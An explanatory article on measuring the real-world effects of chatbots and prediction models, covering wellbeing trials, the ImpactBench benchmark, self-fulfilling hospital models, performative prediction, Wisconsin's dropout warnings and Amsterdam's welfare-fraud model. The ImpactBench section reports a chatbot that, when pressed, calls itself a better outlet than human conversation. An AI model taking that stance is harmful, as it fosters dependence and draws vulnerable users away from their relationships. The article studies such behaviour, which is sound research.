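The last row shows a correlation. Participants decided for themselves how much time to spend beyond the five minutes, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for events during the study. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also have more free evenings to spend with a chatbot.

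The estimates for voice need some care too, because people talked longer when they had a voice to talk to. Average daily use was 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use, so the table compares people who used the chatbot for equally long. If a voice causes people to talk longer, however, the effect of the extra time is part of the effect of the voice. Suppose a voice lowers dependence by 0.10 points among people with equal use, but also adds two minutes a day, each of which raises dependence by 0.03:

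total effect = −0.10 + 2 × 0.03 = −0.04

The adjusted analysis would give −0.10, but a developer who switched users from text to voice would see a change of only −0.04. When Fang and colleagues let the effect of voice vary with daily use, its advantages shrank among heavier users. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether using ChatGPT was good or bad for anyone, only how different forms of ChatGPT compare. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but holidays or the season could explain both changes.

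Two other features of the study could hide effects. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations, so they would have missed any effect that appeared within days and then stayed constant. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study and met its conditions, which included not skipping three days in a row. If people who disliked the chatbot dropped out more often in some groups than in others, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

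### A few very emotional users

An average can stay almost the same while a few people change a lot. If dependence rose by one point in 2% of users and did not change in the rest, the average would rise by 0.02, which is less than any of the differences in the table.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for such users in over 3 million real conversations. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. A language model searched them for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. For most of the about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, any given cue appeared rarely or never. For a small number, some cues appeared in more than half of their conversations.

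These data come from ordinary use and include people whom a trial might never recruit, but they are weak evidence about causes. Some users' conversations became more emotional over three months, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model's behaviour or something in the users' lives was responsible. They consider usage data and trials complementary.

### Effects that build up and persist

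Wellbeing after chatbot use is co-constructed, meaning that the system and the person produce it together. The person's state at the start matters most. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, a participant who began one point lonelier than another ended about 0.88 points lonelier on average, whereas the form of the chatbot made a difference of 0.03 or 0.04. The effect of a design also varied between people. Among participants who were already quite dependent after the first week, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text.

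Both the user and the chatbot shape the conversation. Participants who typed revealed more about themselves than those who spoke, and the chatbot's text replies contained about as much apparent self-disclosure as the participants' messages. Fang and colleagues suggest that this mirroring might explain why text users became more dependent. A test that sends every model the same fixed messages can't reproduce this mirroring.

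Habits also form over many conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated how much people would like such a model later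 and missed their growing attachment to it.

Some effects may last after a person stops using the system. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose measuring what they call the residual human state, which is the state a person carries into later life after a history of using AI. They compare it with the state the same person would have reached by another route:

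residual effect = state after the AI history − state after the alternative history

The alternative could be no AI, a textbook or a different chatbot. Researchers have to estimate the difference from comparable groups.

Suppose two groups start with a loneliness score of 2.2. After a month, the group with a chatbot is at 2.1 and the group without one is at 2.0. Loneliness has fallen in the chatbot group, but the residual effect is +0.1 because it would have fallen further without the chatbot. If both groups are at 2.1 two months later, the effect has disappeared only because the group without a chatbot became lonelier again.

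Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply the idea to four earlier studies, all about learning or judgment. In one, AI tutoring greatly improved students' results in mathematics practice but produced no detectable gain in a later exam without AI. In another, medical students trained with an AI that made one systematic error. When they later worked alone, they repeated the error but were slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right. A single score for "the effect of AI" would have combined a benefit and a harm.

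They also caution that doing worse without a tool doesn't prove that the tool caused damage, since the person may just be missing something useful. Similarly, sadness at losing a chatbot might be a sign of harmful dependence or of losing something that helped. Researchers would have to follow people after access ends to tell these apart, but the MIT and OpenAI trial stopped measuring after four weeks, when the trial ended.

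### ImpactBench

Trials like these take months to run and analyse. ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released in October 2026, is meant to assess models' influence on people as quickly as an ordinary benchmark. It has 809 metrics from 26 sources. Of these, 460 describe something a chatbot should do, such as encouraging the user's friendships, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as excessive flattery.

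A language model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user in conversations of up to six turns and had instructions to push the tested model towards failure. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each conversation and judged whether the behaviour in question had occurred. With ten models under test, this made

809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations

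The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. Their scores for avoiding harm ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%, a much wider range than the 59.2% to 75.1% for desirable behaviour. In one conversation, a simulated user complained that when they told their sister about stress at work, she gave unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed it, it described itself as a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

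The two sets of metrics cover different behaviours, so the gap between 68.7% and 53.1% doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder for models than doing good. The scoring may also contribute to the gap, because a model can often pass a desirable metric by showing the behaviour once, but has to avoid a harmful behaviour throughout to pass that metric. A model with a 10% chance of a lapse in each of six independent turns would get through all six without one only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The simulated users were trying to cause these failures, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often the failures happen in everyday use.

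Nineteen outside experts checked conversations for 18 of the metrics. The majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, the calculation is

kappa = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

This is fairly good agreement, but it is based on little evidence. Several experts rated the same conversations for only four metrics, so the 83.3% probably comes from just 36 conversations. On those metrics, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, which suggests that some behaviours are hard to define. The experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were also among the ten models tested, and a model that judges its own conversations might favour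 them.

### Connecting model behaviour with changes in people

ImpactBench measures what models write in conversations with simulated users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a metric on supporting users' independence doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent. Relying on simulated users is also a weakness, since those in the Oxford trial of medical advice failed to predict how real people would do.

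The MIT and OpenAI trial gives a reason not to assume that good chatbot behaviour leads to good outcomes for users. An automated analysis of its conversations found empathy in 47% of the chatbot's text messages but only 29% of its neutral-voice messages. The text chatbot also reminded people of the value of human connections more often. It would probably have done better on the corresponding ImpactBench metrics, yet its users were more dependent at the end than voice users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Text and voice differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that empathy caused the dependence.

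Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closer to the kind of validation ImpactBench needs. They made five versions of one model that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, and confirmed with 297 people that users noticed the differences. Then they randomly assigned people to the versions and measured the effects on those people. Attachment was greatest with a moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the most extreme one, which people found less appealing. A benchmark that only counted relationship-seeking remarks would have ranked the extreme version as the most likely to create attachment.

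Researchers could validate ImpactBench in this way by randomly assigning people to models with different scores, or to no chatbot, and measuring their wellbeing before, during and some months after use. They could then test whether the scores predict the changes, just as the Oxford researchers checked their simulated users against real ones. Ten models would give only ten data points, and the models would differ in much more than the behaviour being studied. Varying one behaviour within a single model, as Kirk and colleagues did, avoids the second problem.

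Such trials have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on social satisfaction in their trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers need about 400 people in each group. Comparing ten models and a group without a chatbot would take about 4,400 participants, and detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. Nobody could do this for each of 809 metrics, so researchers would have to start with the few behaviours they consider most likely to change people's lives.

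## Predictions that change what they predict

Hospitals, banks and schools use prediction models to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a patient's death, a missed loan payment or a pupil dropping out. Because acting on an estimate can change the outcome, a model can be accurate and still harm people or make little difference to anyone.

### When accuracy rises because patients die

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients for a serious illness, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 40 patients survive, and in group B, 70 do. Researchers train a model on these records, and it gives patients in group A a 40% chance of survival and patients in group B a 70% chance. The treatment is scarce, so the hospital reserves it for patients with a predicted chance above 50%. Among the next 200 patients, doctors treat only group B, and 10 patients in group A survive.

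| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 survive, 60 die | 10 survive, 90 die |
| Group B | 70 survive, 30 die | 70 survive, 30 die |
| Total deaths | 90 | 120 |
| Accuracy of predicting death in A and survival in B | 65% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.81 |

To find the AUC, compare every survivor with every patient who died, counting ties as half. At first there were 110 survivors and 90 deaths, which makes 9,900 pairs. In 70 × 60 = 4,200 of them, the survivor came from group B and the patient who died came from group A, so the model ranked them correctly. In (40 × 60) + (70 × 30) = 4,500 pairs, both came from the same group and had the same prediction. The calculation for the later patients works in the same way, with 80 survivors and 120 deaths:

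AUC before = (4,200 + 4,500 / 2) / 9,900 = 0.65

AUC after = (70 × 90 + (10 × 90 + 70 × 30) / 2) / (80 × 120) = 0.81

The predictions are the same as before. They fit the outcomes better because the hospital stopped treating 30 people whom it would have saved.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. In their hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients with the longest expected survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help most. Doctors do use predictions in this way. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, they use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

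The harm can also be hard to discover later. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that recommends against using a machine to oxygenate the blood of patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If hospitals follow the recommendation, they collect no new data on how these patients do on the machine, and may not notice when better technology could save them.

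### What a change in AUC can mean

AUC can also fall because a model is working. Suppose that without preventive medicine, 10 of 100 low-risk people and 40 of 100 high-risk people have heart attacks. A model then leads doctors to give the medicine to the high-risk group, and only 15 people in that group have heart attacks. The total falls from 50 to 25, and the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

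Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that, in a simple setting, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether a model helped or harmed, if we also know what doctors did before.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Whom doctors treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
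| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions exactly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to look for harm from models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation, but advise against relying on it for new models.

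Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The model in the hospital example would fail this check, because only 10% of group A now survive. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model succeeded either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome.

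A hospital that finds its model miscalibrated will usually retrain it on recent data. The new model would predict a 10% chance of survival for group A, doctors would continue to withhold treatment, and 10% would survive. Because the prediction would match the outcome, the alarm would stop even though the extra deaths continued.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence their own targets. Machine learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use a model with parameters θ, the numbers that determine its predictions. They judge a model by its performative risk:

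PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

The loss measures error, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Because θ appears twice, a developer can reduce the risk by fitting the data better or by changing the data. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these learning and steering.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce. These can be different models, as a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. It is easier to follow if the coin tosses become loans. A bank has equal numbers of strong and weak borrowers and offers lower interest rates to those it expects to repay, which makes them more likely to do so. Its predictions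 and the resulting repayment rates are

predicted repayment = 0.5 + θ for strong borrowers, 0.5 − θ for weak ones

actual repayment = 0.7 + 0.2θ for strong borrowers, 0.3 − 0.2θ for weak ones

If the bank at first treats everyone alike (θ = 0), 70% of strong borrowers repay. A model trained on those data predicts 70%, but using it raises the repayment rate to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, and using it raises the rate to 74.8%. This continues until the prediction and the repayment rate settle at 75%.

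| | Predicted repayment, strong borrowers | Actual repayment, strong borrowers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's exaggerated predictions are off by almost seven points, but they widen the gap between strong and weak borrowers, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. This hurts weak borrowers, only 23.3% of whom repay, compared with 25% under the stable model and 30% when the bank treated everyone alike.

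Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how much the slope of the loss changes when the data do. In the bank example, each round of retraining cuts the remaining gap to a fifth. By contrast, if a forecast of a jam empties a road and a forecast of clear traffic fills it, a navigation app that retrains on the latest result will switch between the two forever.

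A developer can check stability by collecting current data and testing whether another model would fit them better. Optimality is much harder to check, because current data generally don't show what would happen under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

An optimal model is optimal only for the chosen loss. In the hospital example, the retrained model has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for group A. If doctors treated the group, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 40% would have an error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Squared error therefore favours leaving the group untreated, even though more patients die. The theory also allows a loss that counts deaths instead of errors, which would favour treating group A.

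### Can such predictions be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to them. Economists answered in 1954 that at least one forecast will still come true after it is published, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to find calibrated predictions efficiently, no matter how people's outcomes respond to them.

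He also showed that these predictions can be the worst a forecaster could make. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank always equals whatever a trusted forecaster announces. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, but it has the largest squared error of any possible forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also perfectly calibrated, and both have no error, so calibration can't help the forecaster choose between them, even though the first saves the bank and the second ruins it.

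Later work has turned to what people can learn from such data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing and potential users all react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users' reactions make the predictions come true while the wider population's reactions make them fail, so a pilot can look excellent before the launch fails. They also found a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to treating these effects as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, and argues that institutions need to keep responding to them. The objection is persuasive in the hospital example because the equilibrium itself is the problem there.

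### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools predict which pupils will drop out so that they can prevent it. If a model warns that a pupil is likely to drop out and the school then helps the pupil to graduate, the warning was useful even though the prediction didn't come true.

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, such as test scores, absences and family income, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of pupils received a high-risk label, and the department recommended that schools attend to them first.

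*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined an early warning system using data on four year groups with about 215,000 pupils. Almost 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, down from 0.86 in earlier work on the system. Warnings that helped pupils at risk to graduate would also lower the AUC, so the fall doesn't show that the system was failing.

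The scores were too pessimistic for all pupils, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave White pupils a score of about 35% and non-White pupils about 60%. An equal error for everyone would not have mattered if schools used the scores only to rank pupils. With this unequal error, a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to graduate.

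### The effect of a high-risk label

Comparing graduation rates between the risk groups can't show whether the labels helped, because the groups differed from the start. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The system added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each pupil's score and gave a high-risk label if the total was below 78.5. A pupil who scored 75.4 was therefore labeled high risk and one who scored 75.6 was labeled moderate risk, although they were practically alike. Any sudden difference in graduation rates at that point is probably an effect of the label.

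To measure it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side:

chance of graduating = a + τ × (1 if high risk, 0 if moderate) + slope × distance from the cutoff

The slope could differ on each side of the cutoff, and τ is the jump at the cutoff. The analysis included only the 1,888 pupils within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to +11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1.

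The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but they don't show that the effect was close to zero. An increase of 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. So few pupils were near the cutoff that the estimate would have had to reach about 7 points for the interval to exclude zero. If the 4.8 points applied to every high-risk pupil, about 340 more of the state's 65,000 pupils in each year group would graduate on time.

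The method could also have missed some benefits. It compares pupils given two different labels within the same system, so it can't detect anything that helped both groups equally. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* told schools that they could set their own thresholds. A school that did so might have given the same help to pupils on both sides of the official cutoff, which would make the jump smaller.

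If the effect really was small, a likely reason is that a label doesn't help a pupil unless the school has something effective to offer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. About a third of districts didn't regularly log in. Trials of similar systems have also had modest results. In one, which covered 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

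### Helping schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% that each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

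The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but this may not matter. If extra help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group of 4,400 pupils produces about 220 more graduates. This result depends on help working equally well for both groups. Help might do more for the pupils at highest risk, which would favour the full model, or for those closer to graduating, which would favour the simpler one.

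Helping whole schools also allows measures such as smaller classes. Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

The simpler method works in Wisconsin because its districts are so unequal that five of more than 500 high schools account for 10% of dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn that it may not work elsewhere, and later studies support that caution. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites eviction-prevention research in which contacting at-risk individuals worked much better than targeting neighbourhoods. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) found that individual targeting had significant value even in a highly segregated city.

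The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system in October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. In the 2024–25 school year, the state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92%, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. The record is not evidence that the pause helped, because graduation rates were already rising and pupils who graduated on time in 2025 had started high school in 2021, when the system was still running.

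### Evaluating the decision rule

An evaluation of a model that guides decisions has to compare the results of acting on its predictions with the results of a credible alternative. The hospital's alternative was to continue treating everyone, and Wisconsin's was to spend the same money on the schools with the most dropouts. The choice of alternative can determine the conclusion, since a warning system might be better than nothing but no better than a cheaper method.

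The evaluators also have to specify what "using the model" means. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates four steps: the doctor considers the model's recommendation, the doctor decides on a treatment, the patient receives it or doesn't, and an outcome follows. The model's value can be lost at any of these steps. Suppose a model recommends treatment for 100 patients, and treatment saves one in five of those who receive it. If doctors always agreed and every patient got the treatment, it would save 20 lives. If doctors agree in 70 cases and 80% of those patients receive it, treatment saves about 11. Without the model, doctors would have chosen treatment for 50 of the same patients and 40 would have received it, saving 8. The model's benefit is therefore about 3 lives, whereas assuming perfect compliance would give 12.

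These percentages aren't enough in real cases, because it matters which recommendations doctors reject, and they may be correcting the model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues also point out that a treatment that matches the recommendation doesn't prove the model had any influence, since the doctor might have chosen the same treatment anyway.

### When a trial is needed

A randomised trial is the safest choice when a model will decide who gets an important treatment and nobody knows what will happen to the patients who don't get it. It is also necessary when evaluators want to measure the effect of introducing a whole system and have no comparable group without the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which assigns the model to some doctors or hospitals and not to others. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction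 rules* explains that assigning individual patients is a poor substitute because doctors may learn the model's rule and apply it to patients in the comparison group too.

An institution that can't introduce a model everywhere at once can choose the order at random. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. *IMplementing Predictive Analytics towards efficient COPD Treatments (IMPACT)* describes one for a model that helps lung specialists choose treatments. The specialists all begin with usual care and switch to the model at different, randomly chosen times. In any given month, researchers can compare specialists who have switched with those who haven't, so a general improvement in care isn't mistaken for an effect of the model. If managers choose the order, the comparison is weaker because they may start with hospitals that are already improving.

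A discontinuity design can replace a trial when a fixed cutoff determines who gets help, nothing else changes at that cutoff, and people can't adjust their scores to choose their side. It is well suited to deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly, and it can use existing records. However, it requires a great many people, as the Wisconsin case showed, and it reveals little about those far from the cutoff, who may need help most.

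Models also change after a trial ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a new model's effect from an old trial. The method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, and that people rely more on models that perform better. In a simulation of bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, it placed the effect of using a retrained model between 0.62 and 0.74, and the true value was 0.73.

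This could spare developers a new trial for every update to a diagnostic model, since a diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. Skipping the trial would be unsafe for the hospital's survival model, because Zhang and colleagues assume that predictions don't influence the correct answer, and that model's predictions caused the deaths of the patients in group A.

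## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Wisconsin's schools used predictions to decide which pupils to help, but welfare offices have used similar models to decide whom to investigate for fraud. An investigation is a burden even for people who have done nothing wrong. Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications to investigate. The city worked hard to make the model fair, but dropped it after a pilot on real applications.

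The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city gave the reporters the model and its documentation. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals.

### What the city wanted

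Dutch authorities had already caused several scandals with such systems. In the most serious, they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the national government in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes how Amsterdam hoped to do better.

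In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to choose which applications to investigate instead, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), people who receive too much have to pay it back, and preventing this debt mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

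Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the result. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies, inputs that reveal such traits indirectly, as a postal code can reveal ethnic background. A score above 0.56 marked an application as "investigation-worthy".

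The model could not reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, lists three steps that followed when the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether it needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

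"More often" can mean several things, however. The table shows four measures from the technical audit by Lighthouse Reports, all for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false-positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
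| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. The false discovery rate is 100% minus precision, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity, so these fairness measures are standard error rates calculated separately for each group.

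Amsterdam chose to equalise the false-positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. City officials thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the error rates are tied together by the base rate p, which here is the share of a group that really needs investigating:

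false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

Suppose a model has a precision of 80% and a sensitivity of 60% in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%:

first group = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.6 = 15%

second group = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.6 = 3.75%

If each group has 1,000 members, 500 people in the first group have serious errors in their applications, and the model flags 300 of them. Because its precision is 80%, it also flags 75 of the 500 people without serious errors. In the second group, it flags 120 of the 200 people with serious errors and 30 of the 800 without. Someone without serious errors is therefore four times as likely to be investigated in the first group as in the second, even though 80% of flags are correct in both groups.

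A developer could equalise the two rates by letting the model wrongly flag 120 people in the second group, but that group's precision would fall to 50%. The developer could instead cut the first group's false-positive rate to 3.75% and keep its precision at 80%, but the model would then find only 75 of that group's 500 errors, a sensitivity of 15%.

A different drawback of Amsterdam's measure is that it can be equal for two groups even when people without errors are more likely to be flagged in one of them. If the model wrongly flagged 60 people in each group, the false-positive share would be 6% in both. But those 60 would come from 500 people without errors in the first group and 800 in the second, so their risk of being flagged would be 12% in the first and 7.5% in the second.

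Chouldechova's work came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. The developer replied that the program's precision was equal for both groups. The two claims were compatible because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for White defendants.

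*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, average scores are equal across groups among people who have the trait in question, and average scores are equal across groups among people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so replacing a model with caseworkers does not avoid the conflict.

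When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but a badly built model may have room to improve on several. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) also points out that calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions that people derive from them.

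The Dutch human rights institute's research summary, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), concludes that fairness measures can form part of a legal test for discrimination but are not enough to prove or prevent it.

### Fraud that nobody looked for

The figures from Lighthouse Reports imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had the label "investigation-worthy", and that the model found 44% and 59% of these people. Chouldechova's identity then gives

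Dutch = (0.47 / 0.53) × (0.396 / 0.604) × 0.44 ≈ 26%

non-Dutch = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.333 / 0.667) × 0.59 ≈ 44%

If the non-Dutch group had the Dutch base rate but kept its own precision and sensitivity, its false-positive rate would also be about 26%. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether the recorded base rates are right, and there are good reasons to doubt them.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. A welfare office finds fraud or serious errors only in cases it investigates, a problem known as selective labels, so nobody knows how many errors remained among the people caseworkers never referred for investigation. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgment.

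Selective labels can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 in each group have serious errors. Caseworkers investigate people in group A only on strong evidence, so they look at 50 people and find 40 errors. In group B they act on slight suspicions, so they look at 200 people and find 60 errors. The recorded error rate is 80% in A and 30% in B, although the true rate is 10% in both. A model trained on these records will tend to give higher scores to people with traits common in group A.

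Something similar might explain why Smart Check's bias ran opposite to the caseworkers'. If caseworkers investigated Dutch people on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found anything, and the model would have learned to give Dutch applicants lower scores. The available figures aren't enough to confirm this.

Doubtful labels also weaken the bias tests. When investigators judge one group more harshly, some of the model's wrong flags in that group count as correct. If a model's flags determine who is investigated, they also shape the data for the next model.

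Investigating a random sample of applicants would give a better estimate of the base rates. But if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations would find about 30 cases and burden about 970 people who had done nothing wrong.

### Reweighting the data

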